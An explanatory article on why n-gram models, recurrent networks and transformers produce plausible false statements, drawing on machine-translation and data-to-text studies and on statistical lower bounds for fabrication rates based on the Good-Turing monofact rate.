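# Factual error and fabrication in n-gram models, neural networks and transformers

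## Language models, facts and fabrication

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. It can generate text by repeatedly picking the next word according to these probabilities. Language models range from tables of word counts, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, to the large neural networks in today's chatbots.

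N-gram models, neural networks and transformers can all produce false sentences that read like statements of fact. A chatbot may give the wrong date of birth for a real person, or cite an article that nobody wrote. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited invented cases they believed were real. Most researchers call such output "hallucination", though "fabrication" is the plainer word. The cause may be the model's design, its size, or the facts themselves, many of which appear in the training text once or not at all.

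### How a model picks the next word

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a language model predicting the next word after "so long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with lower probabilities for "your" and "that". To generate text by sampling, the program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and computes a new distribution for the next word. It repeats these steps without checking the text against facts about the world.

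The same numbers also give a probability for any whole text, by multiplication:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_m) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(w_k \mid w_1 \dots w_{k-1})$$

So a device for predicting words is at the same time a distribution over complete sentences, and one can use it for either purpose. Kalai and Vempala point out that the two purposes pull apart. For a phone keyboard, "sandwich" is a good suggestion after "tuna". But if the model goes on by itself to write who ate the tuna sandwich, where, and on which day, the result is almost certainly untrue, however natural each word was in its place. (Current models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The difference rarely matters here.)

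An n-gram model predicts each word from only the previous n−1 words. It estimates a word's probability by dividing the number of times the word followed those n−1 words in the training text by the number of times those n−1 words occurred. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so a model with n = 2 gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". A trigram model (n = 3) uses counts of the words that follow each pair of words. Practical models also use smoothing, which moves a little probability to word sequences missing from the training text.

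A recurrent network replaces the table of counts with a running summary. It reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the current word:

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W e_t), \qquad \hat{y}_t = \mathrm{softmax}(V h_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current word; $U$, $W$ and $V$ are grids of numbers set during training; and $g$ is a simple non-linear function. The second equation turns the state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. As Jurafsky and Martin note, the hidden state can in principle carry information from the first word onward, so the network has no fixed cut-off like the n-gram model's. However, all the information it carries has to fit in a list of fixed length.

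The transformer, today's standard design, keeps a separate list of numbers (a vector) for every token in its context and lets each position draw on all earlier ones. The operation is called attention. From each vector the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$, and adds up the values, weighted by how well query and key match:

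$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", Jurafsky and Martin show the position of "it" drawing most heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things "it" could refer to. Attention together with a small feedforward network makes up a block, and a model stacks from 12 to 96 or more of these. A last step turns the top vector at the current position into scores for the next token, again through a softmax. A name hundreds of words back is directly available to this calculation.

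The numbers set during training, such as the entries of $U$, $W$ and $V$, are the model's parameters. Their number affects the model's capacity, meaning how many facts it can store. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. During training, the network predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Given a question, a base model only continues the text, often with an answer, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin say that one can expect only so much from a model trained solely to predict the next token. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on instructions, example answers and human preferences that turns the base model into an assistant.

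### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a specific, plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each date would have passed for a fact on its own, but his birthday is in autumn.

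Definitions of hallucination in the literature are loose. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error. In a small survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and carries no sign of doubt. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, applies a similar rule in its hand labelling, which counts hesitant wrong answers as a different kind of error. The words "presents as fact" in the definition likewise exclude errors expressed with doubt.

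Some taxonomies use "fabrication" more narrowly. *HAD* (2025), for instance, separates statements that contradict established knowledge from statements that nobody can verify, such as those about invented people or objects, and calls only the second kind fabrication. That distinction depends on what a reader can look up, which has little to do with how the model produced the sentence, so the wider sense is more useful for comparing models.

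Even the wider sense excludes several kinds of bad output. Nonsense is one, because a string like "in Ana Oslo was" asserts nothing and so cannot be false. Kalai and Vempala remark that hallucination was never a major problem for trigram models, since most of their output was gibberish.

Copied errors are harder to distinguish from fabrications. If a model repeats a conspiracy theory from its training text, it has correctly reproduced a false source. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". Copied errors and fabrications look identical to the user, and telling them apart requires searching the training text, which outsiders usually cannot do for a commercial model. The distinction still matters because cleaner training text would eliminate copied errors. In the mathematical arguments about fabrication, models fabricate even when their training text contains no errors.

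A model can also misstate a document it is summarising. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats conflict with a prompt or supplied text as a failure of faithfulness, and conflict with world knowledge as a failure of factuality. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a supplied document, because developers can filter out such outputs if comparing them with the source reveals the mismatch. This remedy is not available for a claim about what a stranger ate for lunch, when there is no source to compare it with.

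Finally, even closely related papers classify mistakes in reasoning differently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. They call this a hallucination that contradicts the prompt, whereas Kalai and Vempala observe that people often class mistakes of this general type as reasoning or arithmetic errors. The second usage seems better, because the answer is a systematic fact, one that follows from a rule. A model with a better procedure can get it right. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts one D. A birthday, by contrast, is an arbitrary fact that no rule derives from other facts, so a model cannot work it out by taking more steps if the date was not in its training text.

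### Three rates that measure different things

The fabrication rate is the share of a model's generated statements that are fabrications. In its purest form, it is measured on text the model writes without a prompt, the setting Kalai and Vempala analyse. In this setting, the model's own probabilities determine which subjects come up and how often.

With direct questions, an examiner decides. Kalai and colleagues write the error rate as

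$$\mathrm{err} = \sum_{(c,r) \in \mathcal{E}} \mu(c)\, \hat{p}(r \mid c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of question $c$ among all the questions, $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives response $r$ to it, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of question–answer pairs that are wrong. The model has no influence on $\mu$. An examiner who asks about Einstein's birthday and one who asks about people whose only trace is an obituary will report very different error rates for the same model.

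The abstention rate is the share of questions that a model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It should be reported separately, because a model can lower its error rate by declining more questions. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another gets 55 right and 10 wrong and declines the other 35. The first model has higher accuracy, 60% to 55%, but gives four times as many false answers. The second model's error rate is 10% if calculated from all 100 questions, or about 15% if calculated from the 65 it attempted. Most tests in common use record only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

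### Ana and Ben

A training text of two sentences is enough to show fabrication. Suppose n-gram models are trained without smoothing on "Ana was born in Lima" and "Ben was born in Oslo", both true. Every sentence a model generates begins with Ana or Ben, with equal probability, and continues with "was born in". The model then predicts the next word from "in" if n = 2, "born in" if n = 3, and "was born in" if n = 4. Each of these contexts occurs twice in the text, once before Lima and once before Oslo, so each town gets a probability of 1/2, whichever name began the sentence. With n = 5, the context includes the name.

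| Generated sentence | True? | Probability, n = 2, 3 or 4 | Probability, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in Lima | yes | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ana was born in Oslo | no | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ben was born in Lima | no | 1/4 | 0 |
| Ben was born in Oslo | yes | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Half of what the models with shorter contexts write is fabrication. It is grammatical and specific, and no false statement in the training text caused it. The models' probabilities match that text, where Lima follows "born in" half the time, but the models cannot connect the town with the person.

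In this balanced case, the error rate on direct questions is also one half, since the models complete both "Ana was born in" and "Ben was born in" wrongly half the time. The rates for free generation and direct questions match only because the two sentences appear equally often in the training text. If the sentence about Ana appears nine times and the one about Ben once, the shorter models start with Ana nine times in ten and finish with Lima nine times in ten, whoever the sentence is about. In free generation, the probability of a false sentence is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. With one direct question about each person, the models err 10% of the time on Ana and 90% of the time on Ben, an average of 50%. The abstention rate is zero in both cases because "I don't know" is not in the training text and the models have no way to generate it.

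The model with n = 5 makes no errors on any of these tests, but it has learned very little. Its count for the context "Cara was born in" is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A common fix, known as backoff, is to use a shorter context when the long one is missing. The model then gives Cara's birthplace as Lima or Oslo, which is again a fabrication.

Without the repair, the five-word model can only recite its two sentences. Kalai and colleagues note that a model like this, which reproduces a random item from an error-free training text, trivially avoids errors, but they object that it fails at the real task of matching the language the text came from. Larger n-gram models tend towards the same behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin trained one with n = 4 on the works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words, and its output included "It cannot be but so", a phrase copied directly from *King John*.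 The model had only six possible continuations after "It cannot be".

For the n-gram model, avoiding fabrication here is just copying. The model can take account of the name only by matching every word from the name to the town, which in these sentences means the entire sentence. A recurrent network or a transformer might link Ana to Lima without depending on the exact words in between, but two correct sentences would not show whether it had. To find out, one would have to ask where Ana comes from in words the training text never used, and then ask about Cara, for whom the only good answer is to decline.

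## Fluency, and why n-gram models rarely seemed to fabricate

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to language models and observe that trigram models are naturally calibrated word by word, since their probabilities come straight from counts in the training text. But these models produced mostly gibberish, which was too incoherent for fabrication to be a great problem.

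A small invented example shows how good word probabilities and gibberish go together. Suppose a trigram model without smoothing learns from three true sentences:

- The minister said that the price of bread had doubled.
- The price of the house was more than she could pay.
- More than half of the house voted against the minister.

If the output begins "The minister said", the next words are fixed until "price of", which is followed in the training text once by "bread" and once by "the", so the model is equally likely to choose either. It is also equally likely to choose "was" or "voted" after "the house", and "she" or "half" after "more than". One possible result is "The minister said that the price of the house voted against the minister." Every three-word sequence in it appears in the training text, but a price cannot vote, so the sentence makes no claim that anyone could check.

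The same model can also write "The minister said that the price of the house was more than she could pay." This sentence makes sense, but it is a fabrication if the minister spoke only about bread. After this opening, the model reproduces the first training sentence half the time, produces the fabrication one time in eight, and writes nonsense three times in eight. Longer sentences from a larger training text have many more points where they can stop making sense, so much less of the output is coherent.

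Fabrications make up an eighth of this output but a fifth of the meaningful sentences, and all the true sentences are copies. A low count of fabrications is therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy if most of its output is nonsense. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information instead of words, since one fact can have many wordings. A model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in natural text.

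### Phrase-based and neural translation

Much of the practical use of n-gram models was inside larger systems, such as translation systems. A phrase-based translation system cuts the source sentence into short phrases, looks up possible translations in a table learned from translated text, and uses an n-gram model of the target language to help choose the combination that reads best. A neural translation system is a language model for the target language that also receives a numerical representation of the source. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) points out that phrase-based systems have an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence, which neural systems lack. A fluent mistranslation is a false statement about what the source says, and a reader who does not know the source language cannot notice it.

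Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared neural and phrase-based systems on German–English text from five domains (law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles). They trained one system of each type on each domain and tested it on all five. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference. The two types scored similarly on the domain they were trained on, but the neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 pairings of different training and test domains. For example, when trained on medical text and tested on law, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system scored 10.2.

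The errors also looked different. For *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously wrong. The neural systems trained on the Koran and on software text gave the fluent but wrong "Take heed of your own souls" and "Switches to paused". There were exceptions on both sides. The neural system trained on laws produced "Sughum gravecorn", while the phrase-based system trained on the Koran produced "And you see", which is fluent but wrong.

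Too little training text had a similar effect. With about 0.4 million words of English–Spanish data, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4, but the neural system scored higher once both had 24 million words. When trained on the smallest dataset, it turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. With sixteen times as much data, it translated nearly everything correctly but called the strategy Syrian. Koehn and Knowles describe the translations from this point on as respectable, but a Spanish reader would have had no reason to doubt the word "Syrian".

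Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison with a transformer in place of the older recurrent design. They trained both systems on medical text and tested them on the other four domains. One author rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them, and judged fluency without seeing the source. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source.

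| Outside the training domain | Phrase-based | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Inadequate | 57% | 84% |
| Inadequate and at least partly fluent | 4% | 35% |
| Fluent share of inadequate translations | about 7% | about 42% |

The last row is the third divided by the second. The transformer produced almost nine times as many fluent mistranslations as the phrase-based system, although the two had similar BLEU scores. Its translations were inadequate about one and a half times as often, but the inadequate ones were six times as likely to be fluent. Most of the gap therefore comes from fluency, as the gibberish argument predicts. One person did all the ratings, and he also classed 2% of the human reference translations as hallucinations. Within the medical domain, the figures were 1% for the phrase-based system and 2% for the transformer, which are too close to show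 a difference between the systems.

### Search, training and small changes to the input

A model's fabrication rate depends on more than its architecture. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, kept the transformer and the medical training text the same while varying the training method and the search. In standard training, the model predicts each next word from a correct beginning, but in use it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Minimum risk training instead has the model generate whole translations and favours those closest to the human one. Outside the training domain, this cut the hallucination rate from 33% to 26%.

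Search affected the hallucination rate about as much. Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial translations at each step, so a larger *k* means a more thorough search for probable output. With standard training, the hallucination rate rose from 27% for *k* = 1 to 33% for *k* = 4 and 39% for *k* = 50.

Wang and Sennrich traced this to the model's probabilities. They compared the probability it gave, word by word, to the correct translation and to a random sentence of the same length from the medical text. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that started wrongly was likely to stay wrong. One system translated a verse warning against those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a natural sentence for a medicine leaflet.

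Small changes to a familiar sentence can have the same effect. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that many common variants of the neural design could produce output unrelated to the source. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the work, they inserted a single extra token into sentences that a recurrent system had translated acceptably. The system then produced unrelated output for 73% of the test sentences when it picked the likeliest word at each step, and for 48% with beam search. The summary gives a figure of about 15% for a very small transformer, which is only weak evidence in favour of the transformer because it comes from one model. Beam search helped in this test, but wider beams made the problem worse in Wang and Sennrich's work, so the effect of search seems to depend on what triggers the error.

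The training data matters too. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) counted a sentence as memorised if a transformer translated it much worse when it was missing from the training set. They put common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one such change produced a hallucination for 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. When they instead measured memorisation by exact matches with the reference translation, a much coarser test, the counts were 8 memorised sentences and 4 random ones.

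In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones. In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared as the "translation" of 1,000 unrelated German sentences. The resulting system translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. A system of the same design, trained only on the good pairs, translated it correctly. Collections of translations scraped from the web plausibly contain such mismatches.

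Most of these systems learned from one narrow collection of text, and larger models have overcome some of their weaknesses. *Salute the Classic* (2024) retested Koehn and Knowles's challenges on Llama 2, now an old model. Long sentences were no longer a serious obstacle, and the model needed less translated text for languages well represented in its pretraining, but unfamiliar domains and rare words still caused trouble. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes hallucinations on unaltered input as rare. Less dramatic errors are still hard to see, and *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that fluent output can hide changes of meaning that show up only when it is compared with the source.

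### Basketball reports from tables

When a system writes a report from a table of figures, a program can check its accuracy more directly by comparing the report with the table. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, collected 4,900 professional summaries of basketball games, each with a table of 628 records on average. They trained recurrent networks with attention, some of which could copy values directly from the table. They compared these networks with a hand-written template that had one sentence for the result, one for each of the six top scorers with the numbers filled in, and a closing sentence. An automatic extractor then collected the claims in each report and looked them up in the table.

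| Test result | Template | Best neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that match the table | 99.30% | 71.82% |
| Matching claims per report | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| BLEU | 6.78 | 14.49 |

More than a quarter of the claims extracted from the neural system's summaries were wrong, yet its BLEU score was twice the template's because its wording was closer to a journalist's. The extractor was imperfect (on a separate set of games, human-written summaries scored only 92%), but human raters also found more errors in the neural summaries. They counted between 1.16 and 2.31 contradictions of the table per sentence, compared with 0.70 in the professional summaries.

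One report generated by a neural model described a team as winning "in front of their home crowd", which was wrong and had no basis in the table. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the phrase appeared simply because it was likely under the language model. The same report described the Rockets as out-rebounding the Rockets, which shows that fluent text can still be nonsensical.

The template also fabricated, because a template is reliable only where someone has tied its words to the data. In its closing sentence, one team's next game was always at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other's was always away against the Bulls, whatever the real schedule was. This didn't count against it in the test, because the tables covered only the game just played.

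Neural systems improved when their designers restored some of that structure. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018) describes a network that first chooses which records to mention and in what order, then writes the text. The network did considerably better than competitive baselines on the same basketball data.

### What else differed between the systems

None of these comparisons isolates the n-gram model. In a phrase-based system, the n-gram model only helps to choose among translations that the phrase table supplies, and the search has to cover every part of the source. The 4% hallucination rate therefore belongs to the whole system. An n-gram model generating text on its own has no source to keep it on topic. The basketball template contains no n-gram model, and its accuracy comes from copying numbers into fixed slots.

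Training data is less of a confound in translation, because Koehn and Knowles, and later Müller and colleagues, trained the two types on the same translated text. But the search procedures differed, and Wang and Sennrich's results show that search alone can change the rate by 12 percentage points.

In two comparisons, neural systems left out more information than older systems did. On news text where both systems had the same BLEU score, Koehn and Knowles estimate that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words and the phrase-based system dropped 2,274. The basketball template also covered more of the facts that journalists chose to mention than any neural system did.

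The clearer change is that errors became harder to notice. Neither system could translate the German verb *einkesselte* ("closed in on"). The phrase-based system left it in German, as "police einkesselte him", while the neural one produced "police stabbed him". A reader can look up the German word but has no reason to question "stabbed". In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot survey by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), users reacted strongly to disfluent translations and were much less concerned about inadequate ones. The older systems' reputation for not fabricating may therefore come partly from their errors being easy to recognize.

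*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats the translation and basketball errors as early cases of the failure seen in today's language models: plausible text with too little grounding. The errors are similar, but translations and basketball reports are written from a source, while a question about a stranger's birthday gives the model no source to work from. Comparing architectures on such facts requires training them on the same factual sentences, which must be short and regular enough for even an n-gram model to write coherently. Researchers have since done this with bigram models and facts about films.

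## Facts seen only once, and a bound that holds for every architecture

Some fabrication does not depend on a model's design, because even a better network cannot supply an arbitrary fact that its training text never mentioned. Kalai and Vempala used this observation to derive a lower bound on the fabrication rate that applies to n-gram models, recurrent networks and transformers. The bound uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which originated with Alan Turing and was published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953.

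### How much the training text has missed

Suppose a source produces short statements of fact, and a training text consists of $n$ statements drawn from it independently. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source is not in the training text. It cannot be calculated directly because it depends on unseen facts. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by $n$. This ratio is called the monofact rate.

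In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements about birthdays, 100 famous people appear eight times each and 200 others appear once. The monofact rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, so about one in five further statements should concern someone new. The rate is a share of statements, so it differs from the share of people who appear once, which is two thirds.

To see why the estimate works, take one of the 1,000 statements out at random and treat it as the next draw. It is new, compared with the other 999, only if its fact appears once in the whole text, and that is true of 200 statements in 1,000. The monofact rate is therefore exactly how often a held-out statement is new, and adding one more statement to the text hardly changes the answer. In symbols, if fact $i$ has probability $p_i$ in the source, the average values are

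$$\mathbb{E}[\text{monofact rate}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

and the two sums differ by at most $1/n$. A particular training text also varies by chance, but changing one statement moves the monofact rate by at most $2/n$, which keeps it close to its average. With 99% confidence, the estimate lies within about $7.3/\sqrt{n}$ of the missing mass, whatever the source looks like. That is less than one percentage point for a million statements, but 23 points for the thousand in the example.

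A model may have stored all 200 of the birthdays seen once and get every one right. The errors come from people it has never seen, and the count of 200 helps to estimate what share of future statements will be about them.

### Calibration over statements

Calibration over whole statements needs an exact definition before it can go into a formula. Kalai and Vempala put all the statements to which a model gives the same probability into one group. They then compare the model's total probability for the group, $\hat{p}(B)$, with the source's total, $p(B)$. The model is calibrated if the totals match in every group, and its miscalibration is half the sum of the differences:

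$$\mathrm{Mis} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{B} \left|\,p(B) - \hat{p}(B)\,\right|$$

This runs from 0 to 1. (They also prove versions with coarser groups, which behave in much the same way.)

The sentences about Ana and Ben show that calibration is a weak requirement. The n-gram models with short contexts give each of the four possible sentences a probability of 1/4, so all four fall into one group, which has a total probability of 1 under both the model and the source. These models are therefore perfectly calibrated, even though half of the sentences they write are false. The model with n = 5 gives each true sentence a probability of 1/2. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it makes no errors, because the source has only two facts and the model has seen both.

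### From unseen facts to false statements

Suppose the facts are ones like who ate what for lunch, where and on which day, and the missing mass is 20%, meaning that the source gives 20% of its probability to facts that are not in the training text. If the model keeps seen and unseen statements in separate groups, calibration requires it to give the unseen ones 20% in total. Giving seen and unseen statements the same value would put them in one group and could shift some of that probability, but Kalai and Vempala prove that this makes little difference on average. Unseen statements vastly outnumber seen ones, so most of a shared group's probability still goes to the unseen ones.

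About a fifth of the model's output therefore consists of statements that were not in its training text. A few of these are true, but the model has no information about which, and there are vastly more false lunches than real ones. Nearly the whole fifth is fabrication. With probability at least 99% over the choice of source and training text,

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

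where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of true statements of the kind in question and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of plausible false ones. The last two terms cover bad luck with the source and with the sample. Nothing about the architecture enters the argument, which treats training as any procedure that takes in a text and returns a probability distribution.

No general proof could give a much higher bound. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts but, at a rate equal to the monofact rate, writes a random unseen statement instead of one of them. The algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and fabricates no more often than the monofact rate.

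### Do the premises hold?

Real training text does not consist of independent samples, because people copy documents and the world changes while they write. This affects only the step from missing mass to monofact rate, since the core inequality is about the missing mass. If a second website copies every document once, the monofact rate falls to zero, although the text contains no new facts and the missing mass is unchanged. Developers also remove duplicates, which can raise the rate. The monofact rate of a web corpus can therefore underestimate or overestimate the missing mass.

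The assumption that the training text is true is less of a problem, because errors in it would only add to the fabrications. The definition of truth needs more care, because this framework counts anything the source could produce as a "fact", as Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation*. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. This matters more for subjects the source covers incompletely than for lunches, where almost any statement the source would never produce is false anyway.

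Kalai and Vempala also allow at most one fact per document, and they concede that documents with several facts might lower the minimum rate.

The bound depends most on the assumption that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day violates this assumption, since a model can guess tomorrow's lunch. Kalai and Vempala give a relaxed version in which an unseen statement may be up to $r$ times as likely as the average one, but this multiplies the third term by $r$. If many people eat this predictably, $r$ becomes too large for the bound to be useful.

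The assumption fails more seriously in science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that if all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, no learning algorithm could discover anything. They add a "frontier" of statements that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. If each frontier statement has a one in four chance of being true, a model will average one discovery for every three fabrications there. If the chance is one in two, discoveries and fabrications will be equal on average. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more monofacts led to more correct proposals. So a model can sometimes produce true statements from the missing mass, and where it can, the original bound overstates how much it must fabricate.

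The last premise, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, fits lunches and invented citations well but birthdays badly. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative for any monofact rate below 82%. Lowering the confidence level to 90% reduces the term to 0.08. For yes-or-no questions, which have one wrong answer for each right one, the bound is uninformative at any confidence level.

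That term also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to appear in the source. Without this assumption, the term grows with the size of the training text, which might suggest that enough data would remove the problem. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that avoids this growth, but they have to divide the missing mass by roughly the number of facts in the source. For a source with a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the bound guarantees a fabrication rate of at least 0.00002%, which settles a point of principle but is too low to matter in practice.

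### Any language model is also a classifier

Kalai and colleagues took a different route in 2025, and it works for birthdays. They start from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which a coin toss decides between a true statement drawn from the source and a false one drawn uniformly from all the plausible falsehoods. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can sit this test if one accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. The model's error rate as a writer is then tied to its error rate as a classifier:

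$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the miscalibration at this one threshold, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the source gives them. If the other two terms are small, a model that misclassifies 10% of the statements must get about 20% of its own statements wrong.

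The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of error separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The same statement has a probability of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the test, because half the test is true statements and the false ones share the other half equally. Each false statement the classifier accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of writing false statements as to the classifier's error rate.

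If the classifier rejects true statements with total probability $m$ in the source, this adds $m/2$ to the classification error. A model calibrated at the threshold also gives all rejected statements a total probability of $m$. Each rejected statement gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and only $|\mathcal{V}|$ statements are true, so the true ones get at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ in total. The rest, at least $m - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, goes to false statements, and $m$ is again twice the contribution to the classification error.

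The result also applies to questions, with $\mathcal{V}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ counted separately for each question. It allows "I don't know" as a valid response, which the 2024 framework did not cover.

### The birthday case in numbers

Take a person whose birthday is missing from the training text. The model's probabilities cannot depend on that date, so one may as well imagine that nature draws it after training has finished. If the classifier accepts every date, it is right about the true one and wrong about all the false ones. If it rejects every date, the reverse holds. Any mixture also averages out to an error of one half. The classification error is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and doubling it gives back the missing mass, which the monofact rate estimates. For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues obtain, with 99% probability,

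$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The paper also describes a perfectly calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. For people whose answers it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. The table applies both results to a monofact rate of 20% with $\delta = 0$.

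| Birthday examples | Sampling term | Any model errs on at least | Memorise-and-guess errs on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no bound | 32.9% |

At a billion examples the two columns are nearly equal, so they determine the answer closely for calibrated models. The lower bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. These counts include only examples about birthdays, and a web corpus of trillions of words may contain far fewer of those than its size suggests.

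The entry for ten thousand examples is missing because the proof's bound is loose, not because models trained on little text are safe. By the Good-Turing estimate, the missing mass is still within about 7 percentage points of 20%, and a model that gives dates for people in that mass can only guess.

All these rates depend on people coming up in questions as often as they do in the training text. If a quiz covered only people absent from the text, the memorising algorithm would have an error rate of 364/365 on the questions it answered.

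### Why training pushes miscalibration down

The bounds would be worth little if ordinary models were badly miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that they should not be, at least after pretraining. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over text from the source. Let $A$ be the set of statements above the threshold. Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. The loss becomes

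$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 - \hat{p}(A) + s\,\hat{p}(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$, the size of which is exactly $\delta$. Suppose the model gives $A$ a probability of 90% and the source gives it 80%. The slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller than one lowers the loss. Training that can make this adjustment has no reason to stop until the two totals agree.

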